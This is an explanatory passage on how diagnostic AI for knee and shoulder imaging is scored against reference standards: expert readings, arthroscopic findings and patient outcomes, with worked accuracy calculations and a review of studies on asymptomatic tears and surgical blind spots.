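# Surgical Findings or an Expert Radiologist's Reading as the Reference Standard for Diagnostic AI

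## How a diagnostic AI is scored and what a reference standard is

A diagnostic AI for medical images is a program that takes a scan and outputs a finding or the probability of one. Researchers measure its accuracy by running it on scans for which they already have an answer and counting how often its output matches. In joint imaging, that answer usually comes from a surgeon who looked inside the joint or an experienced radiologist who read the same scan, and the two do not always agree.

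Suppose an AI flags a torn meniscus on a knee MRI, but a radiologist who reads the same images finds no tear. Some weeks later, a surgeon puts a camera into the knee and finds a tear. The AI may have been right and the radiologist wrong, but a researcher who had scored the AI against the radiologist's reading before the operation would have recorded a false alarm. Whether the AI counts as right depends on what it was supposed to detect and whose finding it is scored against.

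A knee has two menisci, C-shaped pads of cartilage between the thighbone and the shinbone. The medial meniscus is on the inner side of the knee and the lateral meniscus is on the outer side. The anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) runs through the middle of the joint and keeps the shinbone from sliding forward. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to produce stacks of thin cross-sectional images called slices. In arthroscopy, a surgeon passes a small camera into the joint, looks at the menisci and ligaments directly, feels them with a probe, and can often treat them in the same session. About half of arthroscopic knee operations in the United States treat meniscus tears (Fritz and Fritz, 2021, *Artificial intelligence for MRI diagnosis of joints*).

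The terms used to score diagnostic AI come from older work on medical tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy, defines the index test as the test under evaluation, which here is the AI's reading of the scan. The target condition is the disease or state that the index test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. Researchers score the AI by comparing its output with the result of the reference standard for each patient.

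In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) want researchers to define the target condition first, precisely enough that someone who knew everything about a patient could say whether the patient had it. Since nobody does, the researchers then choose a procedure, such as a biopsy, to stand in for that knowledge. They can then measure only agreement between the index test and the stand-in. Whether that agreement amounts to accuracy depends on how well the stand-in tracks the condition.

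### What the AI is meant to detect

For a meniscus, the word "tear" can name at least three target conditions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A tear in the tissue means that the fibres of the meniscus have parted, whether or not any scan shows it.

Whether a meniscus has a visible tear depends on both the scan and the rule for reading it. Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford described MRNet, an early AI they built for knee MRI, in *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging* (2018). Their written rule counted a meniscus as torn if increased signal reached its surface on at least two slices, or if its shape was abnormal. *A Machine Learning Approach for Knee Injury Detection from Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2023) requires tear lines on at least three slices or an abnormal shape. A normally shaped meniscus with such lines on exactly two slices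 therefore counts as torn under the Stanford rule but not under the later one.

Saying that a tear explains a patient's symptoms is a claim about cause. Fritz and Fritz put the prevalence of degenerative meniscus tears at 19% among people in their fifties and 56% among those between 70 and 90. They add that some tears, such as horizontal ones whose edges still lie together, often cause no symptoms. So an older patient with a painful knee may have a real tear, visible both on MRI and at surgery, but be in pain for another reason, such as arthritis.

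In the opening example, the surgeon's finding makes it likely that the AI was right about the tissue, but doesn't establish whether it was right about the image. If several experts reread the scan and still saw nothing that met their rule, by that rule there was no visible tear, and the AI either detected a trace the experts could not see or guessed. Neither the scan nor the camera shows whether the tear caused the patient's pain.

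### From counts to sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers run an AI on 100 knees and that their reference standard gives a tear in 40 of them.

| | Reference standard: tear | Reference standard: no tear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: tear | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| AI: no tear | 8 | 54 | 62 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 32 knees are true positives, the 8 are false negatives, the 6 are false positives, and the 54 are true negatives. Sensitivity, the share of knees with the target condition that the AI flags, is 32/40, or 80%. Specificity, the share of knees without the condition that the AI does not flag, is 54/60, or 90%. Accuracy, the share of all knees on which the AI and the reference standard match, is 86/100, or 86%.

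Accuracy is easy to misread because it depends on how common tears are. A program that labeled all of these knees "no tear" would have an accuracy of 60% and a sensitivity of zero. In a clinic where one knee in twenty had a tear, the same program would be 95% accurate and still detect no tears.

Kappa corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce. The AI gives a tear in 38% of the knees and the reference standard in 40%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would come out positive in 0.38 × 0.40 = 15.2% of knees and both negative in 0.62 × 0.60 = 37.2%, which makes 52.4% agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

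(0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.71

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The program that always answers "no tear" gets 0. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human readers when neither counts as correct. Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies*, used it this way for trainee radiologists who read knee scans with and without an AI's help.

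All of these figures assume that the reference standard puts every knee in the correct column. If the reference standard is wrong about a knee, an AI that read it correctly is scored as wrong. If the AI and the reference standard make the same mistake, the AI is scored as correct. Shared errors are mistakes that the two make together more often than chance would produce. The 80% and 90% above are therefore apparent sensitivity and specificity, meaning that they are measured against one reference standard, and the true values may be higher or lower. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, and that estimates of them differ when researchers define the reference standard differently.

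Most AI models output a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a tear. Bien and colleagues used 0.5 for MRNet. According to Fritz and Fritz's summary, the model had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74% for meniscal tears at that cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more tears but raised more false alarms. Vuskov and colleagues instead chose cut-offs using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

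The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible cut-off, with sensitivity on one axis and the false-alarm rate on the other. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number that doesn't depend on choosing a cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen knee with a tear gets a higher score than a randomly chosen knee without one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. MRNet's AUC for meniscal tears was 0.847, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.780 to 0.914. That interval accounts for chance in which 120 knees were included in the test, but not for errors in the reference standard.

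Such mistakes matter for the AUC as much as for sensitivity. Suppose five knees have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the knees that scored 0.9 and 0.4 are torn according to the reference standard. Of the six possible pairs of a torn knee and an intact one, the torn knee has the higher score in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the 0.6 knee is also torn according to a different reference standard, there are again six pairs, but the torn knee has the higher score in all of them, so the AUC rises to 1 even though the AI's scores haven't changed.

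The counts also depend on which patients are included and how researchers handle poor-quality scans. Fierenz and colleagues describe a hypothetical CT study of 40 patients with lung cancer and 160 without, many of whom cough during the scan. Reading the blurred images as they are gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Counting every patient who coughed as positive gives 90% and 69%, and excluding them gives 75% and 92%.

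Studies often leave out difficult cases, which tends to make the test look more accurate than it is. In a 2019 study that Fritz and Fritz review, Chang and colleagues excluded partial ACL tears and ligaments with mucoid degeneration, which can resemble a tear. Their AI then found every tear in a small test set. Sometimes patients don't receive the reference standard, and if those with a positive scan are more likely to receive it, the result is verification bias.

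### Labels for training and labels for testing

Developers train a diagnostic AI on labeled scans, adjusting it until its outputs fit the labels, and then test it on other scans. In *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I.-based Medical Imaging Papers*, Kline, Kitamura and colleagues (2022) recommend splitting the scans by patient, so that no patient's scans appear in both the training and test sets. The test scans also have labels, which may come from a different source than the training labels.

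Bien and colleagues used different sources of labels to train and test MRNet. For the 1,130 training scans, they used report labels, taken from radiologists' routine clinical reports. For the 120 test scans, they used an expert reading, the majority vote of three musculoskeletal radiologists who read the images again. They also had report labels for the test scans, which showed 59 meniscal tears, compared with 65 in the expert reading. The two labels differed for at least six knees, and possibly more, since differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. For ACL tears, the counts were 57 and 58. The two sources were not independent, because the three radiologists had access to the original reports.

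A public competition in 2026 had much the same division. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) invited developers to build models that detect knee abnormalities. RSNA gathered more than 5,000 knee MRI exams with their original reports, and expert radiologists annotated the exams used for scoring, according to AuntMinnie's *RSNA launches 2026 Knee Abnormality Detection AI Challenge*. In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, one entrant, Kooklan (2026), compared labels that a language model extracted from the reports with the expert labels, using the 58 training knees that had both.

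The experts found a medial meniscus tear in 26 of those knees, and the original radiologists had reported one in 24 of the 26. The radiologists had also reported a tear in 5 of the 32 knees where the experts found none. If the reports are the index test and the experts the reference standard, and a report that doesn't mention the meniscus counts as negative, the reports have a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 84%. If the reports are the reference standard instead, the experts have a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 93%. Kappa is 0.76 either way because its formula treats both sides alike, but calculating sensitivity and specificity requires someone to decide first which side counts as correct.

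Other findings matched less well. The experts saw an effusion (excess fluid in the joint) in 35 knees, but the original radiologists had reported it in 18. Kooklan points out that radiologists write for the referring clinician, leave out findings irrelevant to the clinician's question and grade others by local habit. A model trained on labels taken from reports learns these habits too.

Errors in training labels tend to make an AI worse, which a good test set will reveal, but errors in test labels make its measured performance wrong, and nothing else in the study may reveal that. Kooklan tried adjusting the AI's scores according to how often reports from each group of scanners recorded a finding as present. This raised agreement with the reports but did not improve agreement with the experts, so a test that used only report labels would have made the correction look like an improvement.

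A single paper can also use two reference standards. Vuskov and colleagues used report labels for 23 knee conditions both to train their AI and to compute its AUCs. For the 50 scans on which they tested the trainees, two radiologists reread the images and agreed on the answers. The AUCs therefore measure agreement with routine reports, while the trainees' sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with an expert reading.

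The word "validation" is also confusing. Bien and colleagues use it for their 120 test scans, but in machine learning it often means the scans developers use to tune a model. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) discourage the word in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They prefer "internal testing" for a held-out part of the developers' own data and "external testing" for data from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

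### "Reference standard" and "ground truth"

Machine-learning papers often call their labels the ground truth. Tejani and colleagues trace the phrase to meteorology, where it means observations made on the ground rather than by remote sensing. They advise authors to write "reference standard" instead, because "ground truth" suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth, while a medical label may be uncertain. They also advise against "gold standard", a term borrowed from monetary history. Bossuyt and colleagues reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard free of error.

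The term "ground truth" can obscure differences between reference standards. *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis of studies on ACL tears, has a table column headed "Ground truth" whose entries include radiologists, orthopaedic surgeons and arthroscopy. The accuracy figures in different rows therefore measure agreement with different things. RSNA still used the older wording when it announced its 2026 competition, calling expert annotations the "standard of truth".

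Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates the probability that the AI's answer matches that of a future qualified reader, without assuming that either is right about the tissue.

The knee on which the AI, the radiologist and the surgeon disagreed has three possible reference standards. One is the patient's outcome, which researchers judge by following the patient to see whether the course of the symptoms, with or without treatment, fits the finding. Another is a surgical reference, which is what the surgeon saw or probed at arthroscopy, usually taken from the operation report. The third is an expert reading, in which one or more experienced radiologists examine the images and settle any disagreement by vote or discussion.

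## Why patients' outcomes rarely settle what an image showed

An outcome is what happens to the patient after the scan, such as whether the knee still hurts a year later, how well it works, or whether it needs another operation. Outcomes are an appealing reference standard because people see a doctor when a knee hurts or gives way, and an AI that finds every meniscal tear but leaves them no better off has done little for them. Surgical findings and expert readings also both rest on a professional's judgement. Outcomes seem to avoid this weakness, because patients can report their own pain.

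Asking patients about their symptoms removes the reader's opinion, but researchers still have to choose the question, the period it covers and the answer that counts as bad. In *Incidental Meniscal Findings on Knee MRI in Middle-Aged and Elderly Persons*, Englund, Guermazi and colleagues (2008) surveyed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts. Some pain, aching or stiffness in the right knee during the past month was reported by 29%, but 23% had it on most days. In *Incidental Rotator Cuff Abnormalities on Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a Finnish study, Ibounig, Järvinen and colleagues (2026) asked about shoulder symptoms lasting more than 24 hours in the past week. Among the people who answered no, 60% had had shoulder symptoms at some earlier time. A question covering a longer period would have counted many of them as symptomatic.

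### Missing outcomes

Often there is no record of the patient's outcome to score an AI's reading against. Slides from the National Academies on a study of knee X-rays list images with a radiologist's interpretation as easy to find, because every hospital's image archive holds them. The slides list images with the patient's experience of pain as much harder to find.

Patients who get better have no reason to come back, and those who don't may go to another hospital, whose records the first can't access. Within one hospital, the scan may be in the image archive, the operation report in the surgical record and the physiotherapist's notes somewhere else, with nothing to link a complaint about "the knee" to a particular scan of the left knee. Some outcomes, such as arthritis or a knee replacement, take a decade to appear. By then the patient may have a new tear, and the AI is out of date.

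Studies designed to follow patients also lose many of them. *Knee Arthroscopic Surgery in Middle-Aged Patients With Meniscal Symptoms* (Sonesson, Springer and colleagues, 2024) reports the ten-year follow-up of a Swedish trial that compared exercise alone with exercise plus arthroscopy. Of the 142 participants still alive, 110 answered the questionnaires and 95 had an X-ray.

Gaps in follow-up would matter less if they were random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI finds no knee tear in 100 patients, and 20 of them still have knee pain a year later. Fifteen of those 20 return to the same hospital, as do 20 of the 80 without pain, for unrelated reasons. Among the 35 patients who return, 43% are in pain. If researchers count everyone who stayed away as recovered, they get 15%. They couldn't determine the true figure, 20%, from the hospital's records.

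Developers have mostly not tried to use patients' outcomes to settle what an image showed. *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* lists the ground truths for its 36 studies of ACL tears, and patients' outcomes are not among them.

### How treatment breaks the link

Even with complete records, outcomes can mislead because doctors treat what they find. Say an AI correctly detects a meniscus tear in a young football player, a surgeon stitches it, and the knee is pain-free a year later. A teammate with a sprain and an intact meniscus is also pain-free after a year. A researcher who takes a good outcome as evidence of an intact meniscus would count the AI's correct finding as a false positive, and would make this error more often the better the treatment works.

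Improvement after surgery does not prove that the tear was there and mattered. People also improve because time passes, because they exercise, because they expect to, and because they tend to see a doctor when the pain is at its worst. To separate these effects from the effect of the operation, researchers need a comparison group of patients who believe they had the operation.

The Finnish FIDELITY trial compared sham surgery with arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, in which the surgeon trims away the torn part of the meniscus. Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues (2013) first reported on its 146 patients, aged 35 to 65, in *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy versus Sham Surgery for a Degenerative Meniscal Tear*. All had had knee symptoms for more than three months and had a medial meniscus tear from wear, confirmed by both MRI and arthroscopy. The team excluded people whose symptoms had begun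 with an obvious injury or whose knee had recently locked. Once the camera was in the joint, the team used sealed envelopes to assign 70 patients to trimming and 76 to sham surgery, in which staff imitated the sounds and sensations of the procedure but left the tear alone. Neither the patients nor the people who assessed them knew which procedure each patient had received.

*Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* (Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues, 2020) reports that after five years, the surgery and sham surgery groups had both improved a lot, and by about the same amount. On a meniscus questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is best, the average rose from 56 to 84 in the surgery group and from 53 to 85 in the sham group. Average pain after exercise fell from about 6 out of 10 to about 2 in both groups.

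The sham group is the most relevant one for scoring an AI. Its 76 patients went home with a tear that two methods had confirmed, and five years later most of the group's pain after exercise was gone. A researcher who had only the follow-up questionnaires would have judged many of those knees intact. The trial had no group of patients without tears, though, so it can't show how much better or worse such patients would have done.

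By ten years, an outcome may partly reflect the operation itself. HealthDay's *partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) reports on 64 surgery patients and 69 sham patients followed for that long. The surgery group scored worse on the meniscus questionnaire (9.4 points lower) and for pain after exercise (0.86 points higher). Both differences are smaller than the 15.5 and 2.0 points that the trial's designers had set as the least that would matter to a patient. Arthritis had progressed on X-ray in 81% of the surgery group and 70% of the sham group, and 12% of the surgery group had had a knee replacement or an operation to realign the shinbone, compared with 4% of the sham group. If trimming the meniscus caused even part of these differences, a correct reading of the scan could lead to an operation that made the outcome worse.

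### Tears without pain

Even without treatment, symptoms may not match what the image shows, because many people have knee tears that don't hurt. To find out how many, researchers have to scan people who did not see a doctor about a knee problem.

Englund and colleagues recruited participants by dialling random telephone numbers and scanned the right knees of 991 people aged 50 to 90. The readers did not know who had symptoms, and they used a two-slice rule much like the one for MRNet. They found tears in 31% of the knees. Of the people with a tear whose symptoms were on record, 61% (180 of 297) had had no pain, aching or stiffness in that knee during the previous month. Fritz and Fritz's figures for degenerative tears match the lowest and highest results in this study, but those results come from groups that differ in sex as well as age. A torn or destroyed meniscus was present in 19% of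 women in their fifties and 56% of men over 70. Among men in their fifties, the figure was 32%.

In *Prevalence of abnormal findings in 230 knees of asymptomatic adults*, Horga, Hirschmann and colleagues (2020) scanned both knees of 115 inactive volunteers in London who had no knee symptoms or history of knee injury. Their median age was 44, and the scanner was stronger than the one used in Framingham. Some structure was abnormal in 97% of the knees, but that figure includes very slight changes because the researchers counted anything above grade zero. The 30% rate of meniscus tears is more informative, though it is high for this kind of study. Horga and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 10% from 44 earlier studies, and they suggest that differences in scanners and in the people scanned explain much of the variation between studies.

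Ibounig and colleagues scanned both shoulders of 602 Finns aged 41 to 76, a sample meant to represent the country's population, and two radiologists read each scan independently. The rotator cuff, the group of tendons that holds the upper arm in its socket, was abnormal in 98% of the shoulders with symptoms and 96% of those without. An AI that detected these abnormalities perfectly would therefore have a specificity of about 4% if it were scored against symptoms.

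Full-thickness tears, which go all the way through a tendon, were more common in painful shoulders (14.6%) than in the others (6.5%), although 75 of the 96 tears were in shoulders without symptoms. The difference fell to 0.8 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for other abnormalities on the scan and for the results of a physical examination. Adjusting for the examination is open to question, because if a torn tendon makes the arm weak or sore when a surgeon tests it, the adjustment removes part of the tear's own effect. When the researchers adjusted for the other scan findings but not the examination, the difference was still 6.7 points.

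### A perfect tear detector scored against pain

The Framingham data are detailed enough to show how a flawless AI would score against participants' symptoms. Such an AI would agree with Englund and colleagues' readers on every knee, so its sensitivity and specificity for a tear visible on MRI would both be 100%. If the same output were scored against the participants' own answers, a knee would count as positive if it had pain, aching or stiffness on most days. The 942 people with complete data would then divide as follows.

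| | Frequent symptoms | No frequent symptoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: tear | 98 | 192 | 290 |
| AI: no tear | 119 | 533 | 652 |
| Total | 217 | 725 | 942 |

Sensitivity is now 98/217, or 45%, and specificity is 533/725, or 74%. Accuracy is 67%, which is lower than the 77% that would result from labeling every knee symptom-free. Kappa is 0.17. The AI read every scan correctly, but anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that it was poor at reading MRI.

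The scores also depend heavily on who is in the sample. For frequent symptoms, the perfect detector has a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 40% among people with arthritis on X-ray, compared with 32% and 77% among people without it. The detector reads the scans equally well in both groups, but arthritic knees have more tears whether or not they hurt. Tears are present in 63% of arthritic knees with frequent symptoms and 60% of those without them.

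The 100% figures are for detecting a visible tear, and the 45% and 74% are for detecting a knee that hurts on most days. Neither pair is for detecting a tear that causes symptoms, which is what a surgeon deciding whether to operate would most like to know about. Of the 98 people who had both a tear and frequent symptoms, 57 also had arthritis, which could explain the pain by itself. To raise the 74% specificity, a developer would have to train the AI not to report some of the 192 real tears in the top row.

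### What the critics of these studies say

Most of the people in these studies were middle-aged or older, and their tears came from wear. An outcome might be a better guide to what the scan showed in a 20-year-old who twisted a knee last week. The British Association for Surgery of the Knee, BASK (2026), makes a similar point in its response to press coverage of the ten-year FIDELITY results. It accepts that surgeons should not offer trimming as the first treatment for worn menisci. But it objects that the trial excluded injured and locked knees, where it considers surgery most clearly beneficial, and that no patients had a repair, in which the surgeon stitches the meniscus instead of trimming it. BASK adds that surgeons saw cartilage damage at arthroscopy in between 67% and 80% of the participants, so perhaps few of them had a problem that trimming could have fixed.

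Teppo Järvinen, one of the trial's leaders, disagrees about injuries. In the interview *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy Provided No Benefit Over Placebo Surgery* (2026), he cites two randomised trials in which trimming was not meaningfully better than exercise therapy, even in young people whose symptoms had started suddenly. Those trials don't address repair, so BASK's objection still stands there. BASK's suggestion that FIDELITY did not concern mechanical symptoms is weaker, because nearly half the patients reported catching or locking at enrolment, and after five years such symptoms were more common in the group that had the trimming.

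In KFF Health News' *Knee Pain?*, Robert Brophy, who directs orthopaedic clinical research at Washington University in St. Louis, favours "judicious use" of the operation in older patients but says that "many patients do benefit".

This dispute is about what causes pain and who should have surgery. Nobody in it doubts that the FIDELITY patients had torn menisci. BASK's point about cartilage makes outcomes harder to use as a standard for tears, because it gives another reason why a knee might still hurt after a surgeon has treated a real tear.

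Meniscal tears are only weakly linked to pain. In the Framingham study, among people without arthritis on X-ray, 32% of those with frequent symptoms had tears, compared with 23% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex and body mass index, tears were 1.43 times as common in the group with frequent symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.90). Pain is therefore a clue about the meniscus, but far too weak a clue to determine what is on one person's scan.

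### Training an AI on pain

A stronger argument for outcomes is that experts may overlook things in an image that matter to patients. An AI trained on experts' labels will tend to miss them too, and if it does detect them, a test against those labels will count that as an error.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of pain in knee X-rays that radiologists' arthritis grades miss. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse, or the grade misses something inside it. The researchers used data on 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it and had rated the pain in each knee. They trained a neural network to predict that rating from the X-ray alone, then tested it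 on people whose data had not been used in training.

According to the slides from the National Academies, adjusting for the radiologists' grade shrank the gap in pain between Black and other patients by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score shrank it by 43%. The network's score also accounted for twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the work as a case study because the researchers built the algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. If the network is right, the standard grade misses visible features of painful knees, and misses them more often for some patients than for others. An evaluation that treated the grade as correct could not have revealed this.

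The result is about differences between groups, however, and the network predicted individual people's pain poorly. Its score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The researchers acknowledge that both figures are low, and they could not say which features of the knee the network relied on. When a radiologist reports a tear, a colleague can look at the same slice and disagree, but there is no comparable way to check a predicted pain score.

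The slides' argument that pain is in the knee if it can be predicted from the knee image also has a gap. An X-ray can contain traces of a person's weight or the clinic that took it, and a network can use these to predict pain without finding its source. Pierson and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. The score still predicted pain within racial and income groups, and they found no sign that it relied on body mass index or image artefacts. These checks make the result more credible but can't rule out a shortcut that nobody thought of.

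The practical benefit is even less certain. In a simulation, replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement, from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative, and they did not test whether anyone would have less pain as a result.

### When outcomes are the right standard

Outcomes are the right standard when an AI is meant to predict them. If a developer says that a program predicts which knees will need replacing within ten years, replacement within ten years is the target condition, and no reading of the scan can substitute for it. Researchers then have to accept the missing records and the long wait. They also have to report what treatment the patients received, because a forecast that is accurate where surgeons trim most torn menisci may be wrong where they send patients to a physiotherapist.

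Follow-up alone cannot show that an AI can choose the treatment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI marks some patients as likely to gain from an operation. A year after surgery, 80% of the marked patients are better, and so are 80% of the unmarked ones, so the AI looks useless. But if a trial had also given some patients sham surgery, 50% of the marked patients and 80% of the unmarked ones might have improved without the real operation. Surgery would then have helped 30 in every 100 marked patients and none of the others. The AI would have marked the right group, but only the comparison with sham surgery could have shown this.

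Outcomes matter less when the claim is that an AI detects meniscal tears. They can be part of a combined standard, adding information about patients who don't have surgery. But to learn whether the meniscus was torn on the day of the scan, someone has to look at the meniscus or at the images of it.

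## What arthroscopy can and cannot confirm

Before inserting the camera in an arthroscopy, the surgeon can pull and twist the knee to feel whether the ligaments hold, because anaesthesia has relaxed the patient's muscles. In *Medial meniscal ramp lesions in ACL-injured elite athletes*, a specialist surgeon did this with every athlete and graded the injured knee's looseness against the healthy knee.

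The surgeon then makes two small cuts, called portals, at the front of the knee on either side of the tendon below the kneecap. The camera usually goes through the outer portal and the instruments through the inner one. The surgeon follows a set route. In the study of athletes, the route ran from the pouch above the kneecap to the joint behind the kneecap, along the gutters at the outer and inner sides, through the inner compartment, across the notch that holds the ACL, and into the outer compartment.

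The menisci lie in the inner and outer compartments, tight spaces that the surgeon opens by moving the leg. *Anchor-Based Meniscal Ramp Repair*, a surgical technique paper, describes keeping the leg straight and angled slightly outward for the inner compartment, and crossing it in a figure of four for the outer one. The surgeon also runs a blunt probe over both menisci and the ACL, because a torn edge can sit in place and look whole until the probe lifts it.

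Operation reports record much less than arthroscopy can confirm. In *Diagnostic performance of 3D SPACE for comprehensive knee joint assessment*, an evaluation of a three-dimensional MRI technique, surgeons recorded whether a meniscal tear was in the front, middle or back of the meniscus and whether the ACL was normal, partly torn or completely torn, and they graded each cartilage surface. To score an AI, researchers often reduce such findings to whether or not each meniscus is torn.

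### Why surgery is independent evidence

A radiologist and an AI work from the same images, so a blurred slice or a normal structure that resembles a tear can mislead both. The surgeon probes the tissue directly, and a flaw in the image does not change whether the tissue lifts.

*Preliminary exploration of deep learning-assisted recognition* (Ni, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that looks for SLAP lesions on shoulder scans. These lesions are tears at the top of the labrum, the rim of tissue around the shoulder socket. The researchers labeled 636 patients by what surgeons found at arthroscopy. Their "normal" group included people whose earlier MRI had suggested a SLAP lesion that later proved absent. If the labels had come from those earlier readings, some of these people could have been wrongly labeled as having a lesion.

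Arthroscopic evidence exists only for patients who have surgery, which distorts accuracy figures. Even for these patients, the evidence has several weaknesses.

### Blind spots

Arthroscopy shows only surfaces, so the surgeon can't see inside a meniscus or see a bone bruise beneath the cartilage, even though the bruise can be obvious on MRI. Radiologists grade abnormal signal in a meniscus from 1 to 3, and *Diagnostic accuracy of Magnetic Resonance Imaging* counts only grade 3, where the signal reaches the surface, as a tear. Grades 1 and 2 may reflect real changes in the tissue, but a surgeon who finds a smooth, firm meniscus can neither confirm nor rule them out. If an AI flags such a change and the operation report doesn't mention it, that is not evidence that the AI was wrong.

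Some surfaces are also hard to reach. From the front, the thighbone partly hides the back of the medial meniscus. A tear where that part meets the joint capsule is called a ramp lesion. According to *Anchor-Based Meniscal Ramp Repair*, surgeons often do not identify these tears from the front. The surgeon who treated the athletes looked for them by pushing the camera through the notch, over the stump of the torn ACL, into the space behind. Other surgeons recommend an additional portal at the back of the knee. A surgeon who does neither may report an intact medial meniscus after seeing only part of it. If an AI correctly flags a ramp lesion in that knee, the finding will be counted as a false positive.

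The roots, which anchor the ends of each meniscus to the shinbone, can fail without a visible gap. *The aspiration test reveals an instability of the posterior horn* includes a category for roots that an injury has stretched but not visibly torn. In the test, the surgeon sucks fluid out of the joint and watches for abnormal movement at the back of the lateral meniscus, which occurred in almost a third of patients with ACL injuries. A surgeon who skips the test may record some of these unstable menisci as normal.

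*Reliable labels, uncertain meaning*, a 2025 review of medial posterior root tears, found only one study that had checked the accuracy of MRI against arthroscopy. Radiologists agreed closely with one another about these tears (kappas of 0.86 to 0.93), but it is hard to know how often they were right without more surgical checks.

### The wait between scan and surgery

A patient may fall while waiting for the operation, or a small tear may heal, so the AI and the surgeon can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans perfectly and finds 40 torn menisci and 60 intact ones. Before surgery, two of the tears heal and three of the intact menisci tear. The surgeon then finds 41 torn menisci, 38 of which the AI had flagged, and 59 intact ones, 57 of which the AI had called intact. The AI's apparent sensitivity is therefore 93% (38/41), and its apparent specificity is 97% (57/59).

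The permitted wait between scan and surgery varies widely. In *Diagnostic performance of 3D-multi-Echo-data-image-combination (MEDIC) for evaluating SLAP lesions of the shoulder*, surgeons operated an average of 3.7 days after the scan, and at most six. Ni and colleagues allowed ten days. *Deep convolutional neural network-based detection of meniscus tears* (Fritz, Marbach and colleagues, 2020), a study from Zurich, and *Deep learning and conventional hip MRI* (Marka, Meurer and colleagues, 2025) both set the limit at three months. To learn how many joints change in three months, researchers would have to scan patients again just before the operation.

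### Reports that surgeons write for other purposes

Surgeons write operation reports to document what they did, to guide the patient's aftercare and often to support the bill, so the structure they treated tends to get the most detail. A report on an ACL reconstruction may not mention the lateral meniscus. A researcher then has to decide whether the omission means "intact", "not examined" or "slightly frayed but not worth treating". Labelling the meniscus "intact" is convenient, but some unrecorded tears that the AI correctly detects will then count as false positives.

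Details in the report can also be wrong. In *Interrater and intrarater reliability of arthroscopic measurement*, 60.5% of surgeons' measurements of cartilage lesions were too small when compared with plastic casts of the lesions. *There is poor accuracy in documenting the location* found that the locations of labral and cartilage lesions of the hip were recorded inaccurately. These errors matter little when an AI only has to determine whether a joint has a lesion, but they matter more when researchers also score it on the lesion's location or size.

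### Surgeons who have read the MRI report

In the 3D SPACE study, the surgeons knew every patient's MRI findings when they operated, as is usual in ordinary care because the scan helps them plan. In *Surgical decision making for acetabular labral tears*, a survey of hip surgeons, 70% named MRI findings as a factor in whether they repair or trim a torn labrum. In Marka and colleagues' study, one surgeon performed all the operations and was also one of the four people who read the scans for the study, although he read them without access to the surgical findings.

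This knowledge can improve the surgical reference. A surgeon who has read "possible ramp lesion" has a reason to look behind the meniscus and may find a tear they would otherwise have missed. But where the tissue is frayed and the finding is ambiguous, the same report may lead the surgeon to call it a tear. An AI that reads scans much as radiologists do can then make the same error as the radiologist and be scored as correct. If the AI detects a tear that the radiologist missed, it may be scored as wrong, because nothing in the report prompts the surgeon to look there.

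Information about the patient can change how a surgeon classifies what arthroscopy shows. In *Agreement in the classification and treatment of the superior labrum*, Wolf (2011) had surgeons classify the same 50 shoulder arthroscopy videos three times. They changed their classification 28.5% of the time between the two viewings without patient details, and 71.5% of the time when the video came with a description of the patient. With the description, agreement between surgeons also fell from moderate to fair.

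The descriptions covered the patient's clinical details, so this is only indirect evidence about MRI reports. Still, surgeons are supposed to base this classification on the appearance of the labrum alone, and the videos had not changed.

### When several surgeons judge the same joint

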